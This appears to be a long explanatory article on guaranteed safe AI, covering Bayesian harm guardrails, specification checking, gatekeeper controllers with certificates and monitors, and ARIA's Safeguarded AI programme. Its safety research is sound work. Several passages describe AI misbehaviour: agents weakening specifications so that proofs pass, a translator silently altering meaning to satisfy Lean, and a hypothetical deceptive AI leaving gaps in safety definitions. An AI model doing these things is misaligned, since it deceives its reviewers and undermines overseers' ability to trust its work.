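Omohundro argues that engineers should design hardware with this problem in mind. Chip makers already follow design rules that give them strong assurance that a chip will work as intended. For physical attacks, he proposes that engineers model the device and a class of attackers, then prove that no attacker in that class can succeed. The proof covers real attackers only if they belong to that class.

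For AI models that people use over the internet, the problem has become easier since Dickson wrote. FlashProve can link a reply to a particular set of weights without the customer seeing the computer. For physical machines, his point mostly stands. Inspectors would still have to examine factories and finished products, as they do for aircraft.

Dickson expected AI to help with proofs, but doubted that it would help with models and specifications before it became dangerous. The computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem needed no model of the world, so it is consistent with Dickson's view as well as the advocates'. Ammann expects AI assistants to suggest parts of a model and produce examples that reveal mistakes in it, while people remain able to audit the whole model. She would not let AI write the models unsupervised, because a misaligned system could introduce errors on purpose.

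### Acting on the worst plausible theory

An AI system might also learn its world model from data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies how to limit the risk of an action when nobody knows which theory of the world is correct. The paper compares the problem to consulting a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory. If the committee votes, the correct member may lose. If it instead adopts the highest of its members' estimates of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct member's.

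In practice, some theories are more plausible than others. Bayes' rule gives each theory a probability proportional to how plausible it was at the start (its prior probability) multiplied by how well it predicted the data. Suppose the delivery robot could take a short cut over an old footbridge, and it has three theories about the bridge:

| Theory | Probability of the theory, given the data | Chance that the bridge breaks |
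|---|---|---|
| The bridge is sound | 90% | 0.1% |
| The bridge is worn | 9% | 2% |
| The bridge is rotten | 1% | 50% |

The average risk, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is 0.77%. A guardrail that used this average and allowed risks up to 1% would let the robot cross.

Bengio and colleagues use a more cautious rule. They rank the theories from most to least probable, and keep each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of that theory and all those ranked above it. They then use the highest risk given by any remaining theory. If α is 5%, the rule drops the theory that the bridge is rotten and gives a risk of 2%. If α is 0.5%, it keeps all three theories and gives a risk of 50%, but the robot has to go round in either case.

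The rule gives a guarantee because data rarely make the true theory look very implausible. If the true theory has prior probability p, the chance that its probability ever falls below p/100 is at most 1%. So if α is less than p/100, the true theory has at least a 99% chance of always staying on the list. Whenever it is on the list, the highest risk estimate is at least the true risk for every action the system considers.

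This result is strong because it holds at all times and even if the system's own actions change the data it sees. Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound that uses only the theory with the largest product of probability and predicted harm. The simpler bound assumes that observations are independent and come from a distribution that never changes, an assumption they call unrealistic. It also holds only after enough observations, and the theorem gives no way to tell how many are enough.

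The main assumption behind both bounds is that the true theory is on the original list with a prior probability above zero. If it is missing, the bounds no longer apply. More data will then favour the theories that come closest to the truth overall, but these may still be wrong about a rare disaster, so the problem of model error remains.

The system also has to learn what counts as harm. Two theories might differ only in that one predicts when harm occurs and the other predicts when somebody records harm. As long as the records are accurate, no data can distinguish the theories. If the records ever fail, the data will favour the theory about records. A small enough α keeps both theories on the list until that happens. If one of them classes tampering with the records as harmful, the system could then avoid tampering.

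### The cost of caution

The guarantee requires a very small α. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a million, 99% confidence requires α to be below one in 100 million. The system then has to consider a huge number of unlikely theories, and some may predict that harmless actions will cause disaster.

Bengio and colleagues tested this in a simple game. In each round, an agent chooses one of ten actions and receives a random reward. The average reward for each action depends on a hidden string of ten binary digits, which has 1,024 possible values. If a reward exceeds a certain level, an explosion ends the game, so the agent must seek high rewards without exceeding that level. A game lasts at most 25 rounds, and the researchers ran 10,000 games for each guardrail.

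With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent often died. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as one that used the average risk, sometimes better and sometimes worse. Since all 1,024 strings were equally likely at the start, a 99% guarantee would require α to be below about one in 100,000, which is towards the cautious end, where the agent could do very little.

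The guardrail overestimated the risk more often than the theorem guarantees, partly because it overestimated the risk of fairly safe actions. But when an action's true chance of causing an explosion was 50%, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated the risk.

The risk limit also mattered. Even a guardrail using the true theory did badly when it allowed a 10% risk per round. Taking that risk 25 times gives a 93% chance of dying.

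Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution as an open problem, and suggest that a human mentor might demonstrate safe actions. They also do not yet have an efficient way to calculate the theories' probabilities or to search for the worst plausible theory. If a neural network estimates the risk instead, the agent proposing actions might learn to find the network's mistakes.

### Scientist AI

Two later papers develop this idea into a design called Scientist AI, a system that predicts and explains but has no goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes using it as a guardrail that rejects an action if the estimated probability of harm is too high. Developers would adapt existing language models for this in the short term and build a more reliable Bayesian world model in the long term. The guardrail would also account for different interpretations of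 a safety rule by favouring options that are safe under all the plausible ones.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* addresses the danger that training might accidentally produce a predictor that hides harm. The predictor's training data would record most text as a claim that somebody made. For example, the predictor would learn from "this author wrote that the bridge is sound" and would have to estimate separately whether the bridge is sound. Training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers.

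The paper's central theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, when possible predictors are grouped by how well they do on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to underestimate harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and that C is small because nothing in training rewards this. Both arguments are plausible, but the theorem doesn't establish either number.

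Even if both numbers are small, the guarantee is relative to what an ideal Bayesian reasoner would believe after seeing the data. The paper leaves open whether the data are good enough for that reasoner to recognise the relevant dangers. Its guardrail also averages over theories. In the footbridge example, it would weight the rotten-bridge theory by its 1% probability, so it loses the protection that came from using the worst plausible theory.

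### From circuits to societies

How much of this matters depends on the safety claim. Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0 to level 5. At level 0, there is no explicit model. At level 1, the model is a simulator that nobody can interpret. At level 2, AI generates causal models that people can test against known science, and at level 3, experts audit those models fully. At level 4, there is a proof that the model is a sound simplification of physical law. At level 5, the specification holds in every possible world, so no model is needed. Different parts of one system can be at different levels. For example, engineers might have a very strong model of a robot's sensors and a much weaker one of the people around it.

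| Domain | What a model can be based on | Main sources of error | A possible guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital systems | Written designs of chips and programs | Faulty hardware and physical attacks | A switch forwards no data from certain ports |
| Engineered machines | Physics and measured tolerances | Wear, weather and unexpected obstacles | A robot is never moving when it hits someone, if people stay below an assumed speed |
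| Biology | Experiments and partial theories | Unknown mechanisms | A virus cannot enter human cells, if scientists learn to model proteins reliably enough |
| Human society | Statistics about past behaviour | People who react, learn and imitate each other | Total electricity demand stays within a range, under stated assumptions |

Digital systems are the easiest to model accurately because engineers built them to follow a description. Engineers can often add a safety margin to a physical machine to cover what they cannot predict, but in biology they may not know which quantity needs the margin.

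Society can sometimes be modelled. Suppose each of a million households has a 10% chance of using a kettle at a given moment, independently of the others. About 100,000 kettles will be on, and the number will rarely differ from that by more than 1%. But the prediction fails if a popular television programme ends and everyone makes tea at once. Ammann excludes problems that depend on individual people's actions in ways such averages cannot capture.

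Dalrymple and colleagues suggest another way to model people, which is to assume they could do anything and assign no probabilities to their actions. This works well for the network switch, which blocks data whatever an employee types. It also works for the delivery robot if the model limits how fast people can move. For a chatbot, it rules out almost every answer, because somebody could react to almost any sentence by doing something harmful. Ammann doesn't consider guaranteed safe AI a promising way to build safe chatbots.

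A reader of Ammann's post asked how anyone could build a sound overapproximation of human psychology. Another reader, drawing on Ammann's proposals, suggested assuming that manipulating a person takes at least some number of bits of information, though nobody knows how many. Ammann had proposed accepting an AI system's solution only if it comes with a proof that it is the only correct one. The system could then only give that solution or decline, so it could choose at most one bit of what it conveys. This would suit some mathematical problems, but most requests to a chatbot have many acceptable answers.

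Restricting the goal to well-understood domains makes it more realistic, but it is unclear how much danger that would remove. Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when they argue that guarantees are feasible, and about powerful general AI when they argue that guarantees are necessary. This is a fair criticism of the claim that proof is the only path to controllable AI. Ammann makes the more modest case that securing software, power grids and water supplies would make it much harder for people or AI systems to cause large-scale havoc.

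Hatfield-Dodds called the whole plan "vaporware" and asked for a demonstration. The proofs about 123 software libraries show that verification can now cover much more existing code than before. They don't address his main doubt, because none of them relies on a model of anything outside a computer.

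## How can people check that a specification says what they meant?

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts a list of numbers, and writes the specification "the output is in order", meaning that no number comes before a smaller one. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The programmer can fix the specification by also requiring that each number appears as many times in the output as in the input.

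No proof could have revealed the condition that the programmer had in mind but left out, because a proof shows only that a program meets the written conditions, and the empty-list program does meet them. Fedorin (2026), in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language*, says that whether a specification fits its purpose is "entirely separate" from whether a program meets the specification. People notice an overly strict specification more easily because the proof fails and someone looks into why, whereas an overly weak one lets the proof succeed and gives nobody a reason to look.

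A human programmer would probably write a real sorting program anyway. An AI model has also learned what sorting is, but training that rewards only accepted proofs will push it towards whatever is accepted most easily. The program that returns an empty list is one line long, has a trivial proof, and runs faster than any program that sorts. A search that favours short programs, easy proofs or speed will therefore select it, and a stronger search will find less obvious loopholes.

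Experts miss such gaps too. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) describes a specification that GPT-4 wrote for finding the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and forbade repeats. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", but a program that always returned an empty result would satisfy it. Lahiri argues that AI makes the old gap between what users mean and what programs do much more serious, because it writes plausible code faster than people can review it.

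### Trying out right and wrong answers

The simplest check is to try a specification on particular outputs, which people can do before anyone writes the program. For the input 2, 1, 2, three versions of the sorting specification give these verdicts:

| Output | "In order" | "In order, and no number is missing or new" | "In order, and each number appears as often as in the input" |
|---|---|---|---|
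| 1, 2, 2 (correct) | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| empty list | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 1, 2 | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| 1, 2, 9 | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| 2, 1, 2 | rejects | rejects | rejects |

All three specifications accept the correct output, but the first rejects one of the wrong outputs, the second three and the third four. Lahiri recommends measuring the share of wrong outputs that a specification rejects. *SpecRL* (2026) has a language model propose the wrong outputs, aiming at boundary cases and other plausible mistakes. The result also depends on the input chosen. The list 3, 1, 2 has no repeated number, so testing with it would not reveal that the second specification lets a program drop duplicates.

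A specification can be too weak and too strong at once. *Spec-Harness* (2026) gives the example of a program that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters alone. An AI-written specification for it passed a verifier without errors, but it would have allowed the program to turn every lowercase letter into Q, and it excluded valid inputs such as "+".

Examples also help when the request is ambiguous. Removing duplicates from 1, 2, 3, 2, 4 could mean keeping one copy of each number, which gives 1, 2, 3, 4, or dropping every number that repeats, which gives 1, 3, 4. Microsoft's TiCoder generates several candidate programs, finds inputs on which they disagree, and asks the user which output is right. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% without TiCoder to 84% with it. The study was small and used benchmark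 problems, but it suggests that people can resolve much of the ambiguity in a request by answering a few well-chosen questions.

### Specifications that hold trivially

Hardware engineers met a similar problem decades ago, which they call vacuous satisfaction. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) uses the specification "every request is eventually followed by an acknowledgment". A system that never receives a request satisfies it, even if the part that sends acknowledgments is broken.

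To detect a vacuous pass, people can replace "followed by an acknowledgment" with "false" and run the verifier again. If the altered specification still holds, the original result did not depend on acknowledgments. Researchers at IBM reported in 1997 that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first verification runs of a new hardware design, and that such passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

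The same check catches the empty-list program. If we replace "the earlier number is no larger than the later one" with "false", no pair of numbers in the output can meet the specification. The empty list has no pairs, so the program still passes, and the check flags it. A program that always returns 1, 2 also fails to sort its input, but the check misses it because the output contains a pair and therefore fails the altered specification.

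Contradictory assumptions are another cause of vacuous results. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) gave Kimina, an AI system that translates mathematics into Lean, a false step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). Kimina's translation declared x to be a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so Lean can prove the statement with 51, 45 or any other number on the right.

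*Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that commercial verification tools now routinely check for vacuity, but that no equivalent check exists for the hand-written tests that usually decide whether an AI agent has finished its task.

### Deliberately broken programs

People can also test a specification by breaking a program that meets it. They might change a sorting program so that it skips the last number, or reverse one of its comparisons, and then run the verifier on the broken version. If the proof still succeeds, the specification may be too weak.

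Some changes are harmless, so a person has to examine the surviving variants. In a sorting program, replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to" may only swap equal numbers, which leaves the output unchanged. *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026) describes an evaluation of this method on 794 programs in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. The method was useful but laborious, since researchers examined 284 surviving variants of 24 randomly chosen programs to find that five of the 24 had weak specifications.

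To check a safety rule, engineers would deliberately build systems that misbehave and see whether the rule rejects them. For example, an agent that may send only the word "running" once a day could be altered to leak a secret by varying when it sends the word. If the altered agent still passes, the specification needs a condition about timing. This method works only for kinds of misbehaviour that someone has thought of building.

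### A second formalization

Two people can also formalize the same requirement separately and use a prover to check whether their versions are equivalent. For sorting, one person might write the repaired specification above, and the other might write "the first number is the smallest in the input, the next is the second smallest, and so on to the last". A prover can show that these accept exactly the same outputs. If one person forgot to require that the output contain the same items as the input, the prover can instead produce a counterexample for the two to discuss, such as the input 7 with an empty output, which only one version accepts.

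Even if the two versions agree, both may contain the same mistake. Butler and Finelli doubted that separately written programs fail independently, and the same doubt applies here, perhaps more strongly when language models trained on similar texts write both versions. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers asked Claude to specify how the database Etcd implements Raft, a published method for keeping copies of data consistent. Claude essentially reproduced the specification in the original Raft paper. The result passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. A second model that knew the paper might well have written the same specification.

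### What reviewers should look at

In the end, a person has to decide whether the specification is right. Lahiri writes that there is no "oracle" for this except the user. Ammann expects people to rely increasingly on trust in the specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the proofs. ARIA's programme is looking for tools that show reviewers edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

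Showing reviewers examples of what a specification permits is a better use of their time than asking them to read formulas. The experts who approved GPT-4's specification would probably have objected if someone had shown them that it allowed a program to return nothing. A reviewer of the delivery robot's specification could watch a simulated trip that meets "never in a collision while moving" and see the robot stop right in front of a cyclist. But the tool that picks the examples still has to find the revealing case, and it may show the reviewer a hundred ordinary trips out of the millions permitted.

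### AI translators that correct mistakes

Companies will probably use AI to turn written requirements into formal ones, so it matters what the AI does when a requirement is wrong. Cornish and colleagues took mathematical reasoning steps that people had marked as valid and altered them to make them false. They had eight AI systems translate both versions into Lean, and a prover then tried to prove or refute each translation. If a false step becomes a provable statement, the translator has changed its meaning.

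All four systems trained specifically for translation did this often, and those best at translating correct steps did it most. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did it much less. These results give a lower limit on translation errors, because the method misses other kinds. For example, it would not flag a translator that turned every true statement into "0 = 0" and every false one into "0 = 1".

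*LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system that checks students' proofs, shows one way this happens. Experts judged that the system had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps but 22 of 117 incorrect ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small error, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the statement containing that error, so the system revised its translation until Lean accepted it, even though its instructions were to preserve the student's meaning.

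A silent repair to a safety specification, even one that looks helpful, would hide the mistake from the engineers who wrote the requirement, and they might have chosen a different repair.

### Can AI work out the rule?

Anthropic's experiment with 21 known bugs suggests that AI is better at applying a rule than at working out what the rule is. When writing informal correctness proofs, Claude Mythos 5 found eight of the bugs without being given the rule and all 21 with it. The rule also helped in agentic code review, in which the model searches the code for bugs without attempting a proof. Help Net Security reports that this method found 11 bugs without the rule and 20 with it.

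The bugs came from four widely used software projects. The model had three attempts at each bug, and succeeded if it found an input on which the faulty and repaired programs behaved differently. Some models could recall most of the older bugs without seeing the code, so memory may have raised the scores. But memory could have helped with or without the rule, so it is unlikely to explain the gap.

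Inferring a rule from faulty code is hard because the code reflects its programmers' mistakes as well as their intentions. If a counter can fall below zero, the model has to guess whether the programmers intended that. A specification that only described what the code does would include the bug, and a proof that the code meets the specification would still succeed.

### Should an AI write the specification it must meet?

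There is a good practical case for letting AI write specifications. Kleppmann would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review the code, and people are unlikely to write specifications as fast as AI writes programs. People also make mistakes in specifications. Lahiri cites experiments in which conditions written by language models caught one in eight real bugs in a collection of large Java projects. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step process in which Claude Code writes the specification, the program and the proof, with testing and human review along the way. The process starts from algorithms published in the scientific literature, so reviewers can compare the result with an outside description.

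The argument against letting an AI write the specification is that it would set the standard for its own work. Tolmach and Klaus point out that an agent rewarded for completing a proof has an incentive to weaken the statement instead of finding the bug. They work for Runtime Verification, which sells verification services and benefits if customers believe they still need experts, but much of their evidence comes from other researchers. In one study they cite, 89.5% of an AI agent's Lean statements compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the intended meaning. In another, AI judges missed a quarter of the faults in AI-written specifications.

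An AI can reasonably draft a specification if people approve it before work on the program starts and the AI cannot change it afterwards. Someone other than that AI should supply the test cases and broken programs. The proofs about 123 libraries partly followed this pattern, because Claude derived the specifications from tests that developers had already written.

These precautions may be enough for a sorting program. They are much less reassuring if the AI might be trying to deceive its reviewers, because it could leave a gap in the specification where they are unlikely to look. For example, it might define a "person" as anything human-shaped and more than a metre tall. The delivery robot could then pass every test with adults, even though the specification would still allow it to run over a toddler. A gap like this is easy to create and hard to find, so for dangerous systems people need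 to write the critical definitions themselves, or at least understand all of them.

### Why "safe" is harder to check than "sorted"

Anyone can sort a short list by hand and compare the result with what a sorting specification accepts. For longer lists, a slow but simple program can try every arrangement until it finds one in order. People also agree on what the sorted list should be, so when two specifications accept different results, a counterexample usually shows which one is wrong.

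A counterexample to a specification of "safe" may only show that people disagree about what is safe. Richens and colleagues and Beckers and colleagues disagree about whether drug A harms a patient who dies on it but would have survived on drug B. A prover could produce this case, but it could not determine whether the patient was harmed. Testing a specification with wrong outputs has the same problem, because someone has to decide which outputs are wrong. Ammann notes that specifications reflect choices about acceptable risk and competing preferences, which is why ARIA also funds work on public deliberation.

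Rules about computers are closer to sorting, because engineers can agree on whether a packet left the network even if they argue about whether it should have. For the delivery robot, they could partly check the specification by replaying each recorded injury from past accidents to see whether it would have been ruled out. But Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, notes that even software designers cannot anticipate everything that will go wrong once people start using an application, and a new kind of robot may injure people in ways that appear in no accident record.

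## How would an AI system with such a guarantee be built?

Suppose people have settled on a specification and a world model for a task, and they have an AI system that could do the task but don't trust it. One way to use it anyway is to put a gatekeeper between it and the world. David Dalrymple, first author of *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, described such a design in his 2024 thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which he directed at the time.

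### The parts of a gatekeeper system

Consider a power line that overloads if its load rises 20 megawatts above the present level. An AI system could keep the load down by choosing when batteries charge and when factories run their largest machines. A gatekeeper system for this job would work as follows:

1. Engineers, with help from AI, write a model of the line and its customers. They also write a specification, such as "the chance of an overload is at most 1 in 1,000". People audit both.
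2. An untrusted AI system proposes a controller, which may be a neural network, together with a certificate.
3. A small checker, which engineers have proved correct, tests the certificate against the model and the specification. If the test fails, the AI system gets an error message or a counterexample and tries again.
4. The approved controller runs the line, while a monitor compares the sensor readings with the model.
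5. If the readings stop fitting the model, a simple backup controller takes over. It might just disconnect some customers, which is expensive but safe.

The AI system in step 2 can be unreliable or even hostile, because with a sound checker a bad proposal only wastes time. Using AI in step 1 is riskier, because no later check would catch a mistake in the model.

A certificate can cover a whole controller or a single action. To approve a whole controller, the checker has to cover every situation the controller may encounter, which can take exponentially long. To approve a single action, it only has to consider what could follow from the current situation, but it must finish before the action is due. If a decision is due every minute and the check takes two minutes, a backup controller has to make the decision.

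The backup controller also needs enough time to work. If it takes three minutes to disconnect customers, and the load can rise by one megawatt a minute, the backup controller must take over by the time the load has risen 16 megawatts, because the load could rise another three, to 19, before the customers are disconnected. In Dalrymple's thesis, the backup controller would perform worse than the main one in return for stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

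### A certificate worked out by hand

Suppose that, under the proposed controller, the load rises by one megawatt each minute with probability 0.4 and falls by one with probability 0.6. Let x be the number of megawatts above the starting level, so the line becomes unsafe at x = 20. The certificate is a function V that assigns a number to each value of x and meets three conditions:

- V is never negative.
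- V is at least 1 in every unsafe state.
- From any safe state, V does not rise on average in the next step.

If V meets these conditions, the chance that the system ever becomes unsafe is at most V(start). To see why, imagine freezing the system the moment it becomes unsafe. V stays the same in a frozen system and does not rise on average in any other. After T steps, the average of V over all possible runs is therefore still at most V(start). Let p be the chance that the system has become unsafe by then. V is at least 1 in those runs and at least 0 in the rest, so its average is at least p:

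p ≤ average of V after T steps ≤ V(start)

This holds however large T is, so V(start) also limits the chance of ever becoming unsafe. By the same reasoning, a gambler who starts with £1, plays only fair games and never borrows has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever holding £100.

For the power line, the AI system could submit this certificate:

V(x) = 1.5ˣ⁻²⁰

V is always positive, and it is at least 1 once x reaches 20. Each rise in the load multiplies V by 1.5, and each fall divides it by 1.5. On average, one step therefore multiplies V by

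0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 ÷ 1.5 = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1

So V does not rise on average, and the certificate is valid. At the start, V(0) = 1.5⁻²⁰, or about 0.0003, so the chance of an overload is at most about 3 in 10,000, which meets the specification.

The same one-line calculation applies to every safe load at every future minute. Mathematicians call a process like this a supermartingale. ARIA funds a theory project at the University of Birmingham on supermartingale certificates for properties written in temporal logic.

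A real grid has thousands of variables, so people may be unable to write down a formula for V. Ammann suggests training a neural network to serve as the certificate. But the checker then has to prove that this network meets the three conditions in every state, which is difficult for large networks.

### What happens when the model is wrong

Suppose the load actually rises with probability 0.45 instead of 0.4. The chance of an overload is then (0.45 ÷ 0.55)²⁰, or about 0.018, which is about 60 times the certified limit, even though the proof and the checker contain no mistake. The certificate fails because one step now multiplies V by about 1.04 on average.

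Engineers who are unsure of the probability can use a range in the model. If they know only that it is at most 0.45, the certificate V(x) = (11/9)ˣ⁻²⁰ is valid for the whole range. It gives a limit of 0.018, which is higher than the specification allows, so the checker rejects the controller.

The monitor can also use the original V to decide when to switch to the backup controller. If the model is right, the chance that the load ever rises 12 megawatts is at most 1.5⁻¹², or about 0.8%. If the load rises that far, either something unusual has happened or the model is wrong, and in both cases the monitor can switch with 8 megawatts to spare. If the true probability is 0.45, the load will rise that far about 9% of the time.

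The rule works because the modelled load changes by one megawatt at a time and must pass 12 before it reaches 20. If a fault elsewhere on the grid suddenly added 30 megawatts, the alarm and the overload would happen at the same time, so a monitor can detect some broken assumptions only when it is too late to act.

The model also lets the load keep falling forever, so that an overload becomes less and less likely. A real load has a lowest level. Suppose it cannot fall below its starting level, and stays there whenever it would otherwise have fallen. Given unlimited time, it is then certain to overload the line. V now rises on average by about 0.00006 whenever the load is at its lowest level. The same argument as before, with this small rise added at each step, gives a limit that grows with time:

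chance of an overload within T minutes ≤ 0.0003 + 0.00006 × T

The limit is about 0.4% for an hour and 9% for a day. This is one reason why the guarantees proposed in Dalrymple's thesis cover a limited period.

### Verified programs instead of a gatekeeper

Developers could also have an AI system write an ordinary program for the job, prove the program correct, and then run it without the AI system. For the power line, this might be a few hundred lines of code that control which batteries charge. Nothing the AI system does afterwards can affect the line. Engineers can take months to examine the program, and can use the same program and proof on every line that fits the model. The AI system can also write the program so that it is easy to prove correct.

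In its current funding calls, ARIA follows this approach by asking teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties, using AI to produce proofs that would otherwise be impractical. ARIA (2026) argues that such proofs eliminate whole classes of exploits. Attackers could still use other methods, but defenders could concentrate their resources on fewer weaknesses.

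However, a fixed program works only for tasks that someone can describe precisely, such as filtering network traffic or enforcing a dose limit. Nobody knows how to write an ordinary program that recognises pedestrians as well as a neural network does, or one that answers any question a user might ask. For those tasks, the AI system itself has to run, and a gatekeeper can only restrict what it does.

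Work on verified software is useful for both approaches, because a gatekeeper's checker, monitor and backup controller should all be programs of this kind.

### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

ARIA's £59 million programme began as an attempt to show that a gatekeeper could work in practice. In the 2024 thesis, ARIA aimed for a demonstration in at least one narrow field, such as balancing an electricity grid, managing a supply chain or running clinical trials. AI would have to improve both the performance and the robustness of existing operations, and its full use in that field would have to be worth billions of pounds. ARIA divided the work into tools for writing models and checking certificates, machine learning to train AI systems that could meet a specification, and applications.

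In April 2025, the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025) announced that nine teams across the UK would work on applications, two of them led by Oxford researchers. One team, from the start-up HASH, studied the supply of medicines. ARIA reports that the team interviewed more than 80 people in the industry, built mathematical models of supply chains and identified promising uses for guaranteed AI. This is useful groundwork, but ARIA's account includes no certified limit on risk and no comparison with existing operations.

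For the machine-learning work, ARIA planned to give £18 million to a single non-profit organisation with strong security. Dalrymple warned in his thesis that the research could make AI less prone to accidents but easier to misuse, because a method for meeting any specification would also work for a harmful one. ARIA paid a handful of teams to prepare full proposals and set a deadline of 1 October 2025 for applications.

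ARIA then cancelled this part of the programme. In an interview published on 28 November, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading AI model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general-purpose models would soon have many of the abilities the programme was meant to develop, which made it more likely than not that ARIA would choose none of the applicants.

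ARIA also dropped a planned second round of funding for applications in physical systems. The aim was to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. ARIA says the plan rested on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, which has since proved wrong. ARIA let the existing application projects finish.

Ammann took over from Dalrymple as director and published a new thesis in May 2026. It gives two reasons for the change of direction. AI had progressed faster than expected, so ARIA moved the £18 million into the tools. International agreement on using gatekeepers had also become less likely to come in time, so the programme would try to make society more resilient instead, starting with cybersecurity. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight cybersecurity projects, including work to contain AI agents and protect code on millions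 of Android devices. Under its current call, a separate team will attack each system the funded teams verify, which should reveal weaknesses the proofs do not cover.

ARIA cancelled the machine-learning work before anyone could train the planned controllers, so the programme is weak evidence about whether the gatekeeper design works. ARIA has not said that the design failed technically. The programme is stronger evidence that the political plan was too optimistic. A sceptic might add that ARIA has moved from power grids and medicines towards software, where models are most accurate. ARIA says it moved because cybersecurity is urgent and information technology projects produce results faster.

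Some supporters outside ARIA have also changed their emphasis. The newsletter *Progress in GSAI* (guaranteed safe AI) became *Can We Secure AI With Formal Methods?* (2025). Its author still likes the 2024 paper but calls guaranteed safe AI "very scifi", and expects more from easier and less controversial work on AI security. The author also dislikes the word "guarantee" because it doesn't suggest several imperfect layers of defence.

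### Would guaranteed systems be competitive?

A common objection is that guaranteed systems would be slower or less capable than ordinary AI, so few people would use them. Dalrymple replied in his 2024 thesis that guaranteed systems need not be as profitable as ordinary AI if countries and companies agree to rely on them for a limited time. He modelled two rivals who each decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside guaranteed systems or to go ahead without guarantees.

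Suppose guaranteed systems earn a share a of the profits of unrestricted AI for T years, after which the restriction ends and profits are the same. Let d be the share of the total value that comes after those T years. The rivals then keep this share of the value:

a × (1 − d) + d

Dalrymple assumed that money a year from now is worth about 5% less than money today. For a ten-year restriction, this makes d about 59%. If guaranteed systems earn 17% of the unrestricted profits during that time, the rivals keep 66% of the total value. In his model, this is enough for each to choose the safe option if the other does. He thought most people expected the restriction to last 30 years and guaranteed systems to earn 3%. The rivals would then keep 23%, and neither would want an agreement.

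The length of the restriction matters more here than how well guaranteed systems perform. Even if guaranteed systems earned nothing for ten years, the rivals would keep 59%. The result also depends on how likely each rival thinks a catastrophic accident is. If both think one is unlikely, each does better by going ahead alone, whatever the other does. The model shows that an agreement could make sense, but not that anyone will reach one. Ammann's 2026 thesis no longer relies on reaching an agreement soon.

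Supporters can also reply that proofs are becoming easy to produce, as the AI-written proofs about software libraries suggest. Dalrymple expects AI companies to help because they need difficult tasks for training their models. Proof checkers can supply such tasks and are harder to cheat than ordinary tests, though the bugs in Lean's kernel showed that cheating is still possible. It is less clear how much easier proofs will become for complex industrial software. Galois, a formal methods company, is using ARIA funding to build a benchmark called Metron, which should help show where AI models fail when they reason about code.

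Even when proofs are easy to produce, uncertainty about the load requires a larger safety margin. If the power line's load rises with a probability of exactly 0.4, the operator needs 18 megawatts of spare capacity to keep the chance of an overload below 1 in 1,000. If the operator knows only that the probability is at most 0.45, the same guarantee requires 35 megawatts. Better measurements of the load might reduce this margin.

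How much this matters depends on what the user would otherwise choose. A grid operator who would never let an unverified AI system control the grid will compare a guaranteed system with today's software, and the guaranteed system may well be better even with a large safety margin. A company choosing a chatbot can already buy a capable one without a guarantee.

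## On which specifications and standards could experts agree?

A guarantee helps a grid operator, a regulator or a court only if they accept its terms. For the power line, they would have to accept the property (the line never overloads), the tolerated risk (1 in 1,000), the method of proof (a certificate checked against a model) and the form of the evidence (such as a file anyone can run through a public checker). People can agree on one of these without agreeing on the others. Nearly everyone thinks cars should not hit pedestrians, but few could name an acceptable rate of collisions. Researchers who verify neural networks share a file format for stating properties, VNN-LIB, but no agreed list of the properties a safe network should have.

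### The safe distance between two cars

Experts have come unusually far towards agreement on driving. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). The rules cover what every self-driving car must do at a minimum and how to check that it does.

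One of the rules sets the distance a car must keep from the car in front. It assumes that the front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, while the rear car keeps accelerating until it responds and then brakes only moderately. The rear car must still stop in time, so the gap has to be at least

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b) − u²/(2B)

Here v is the speed of the rear car and u the speed of the front car. The rear car takes time ρ to respond, accelerates by at most a during that time, and then brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B.

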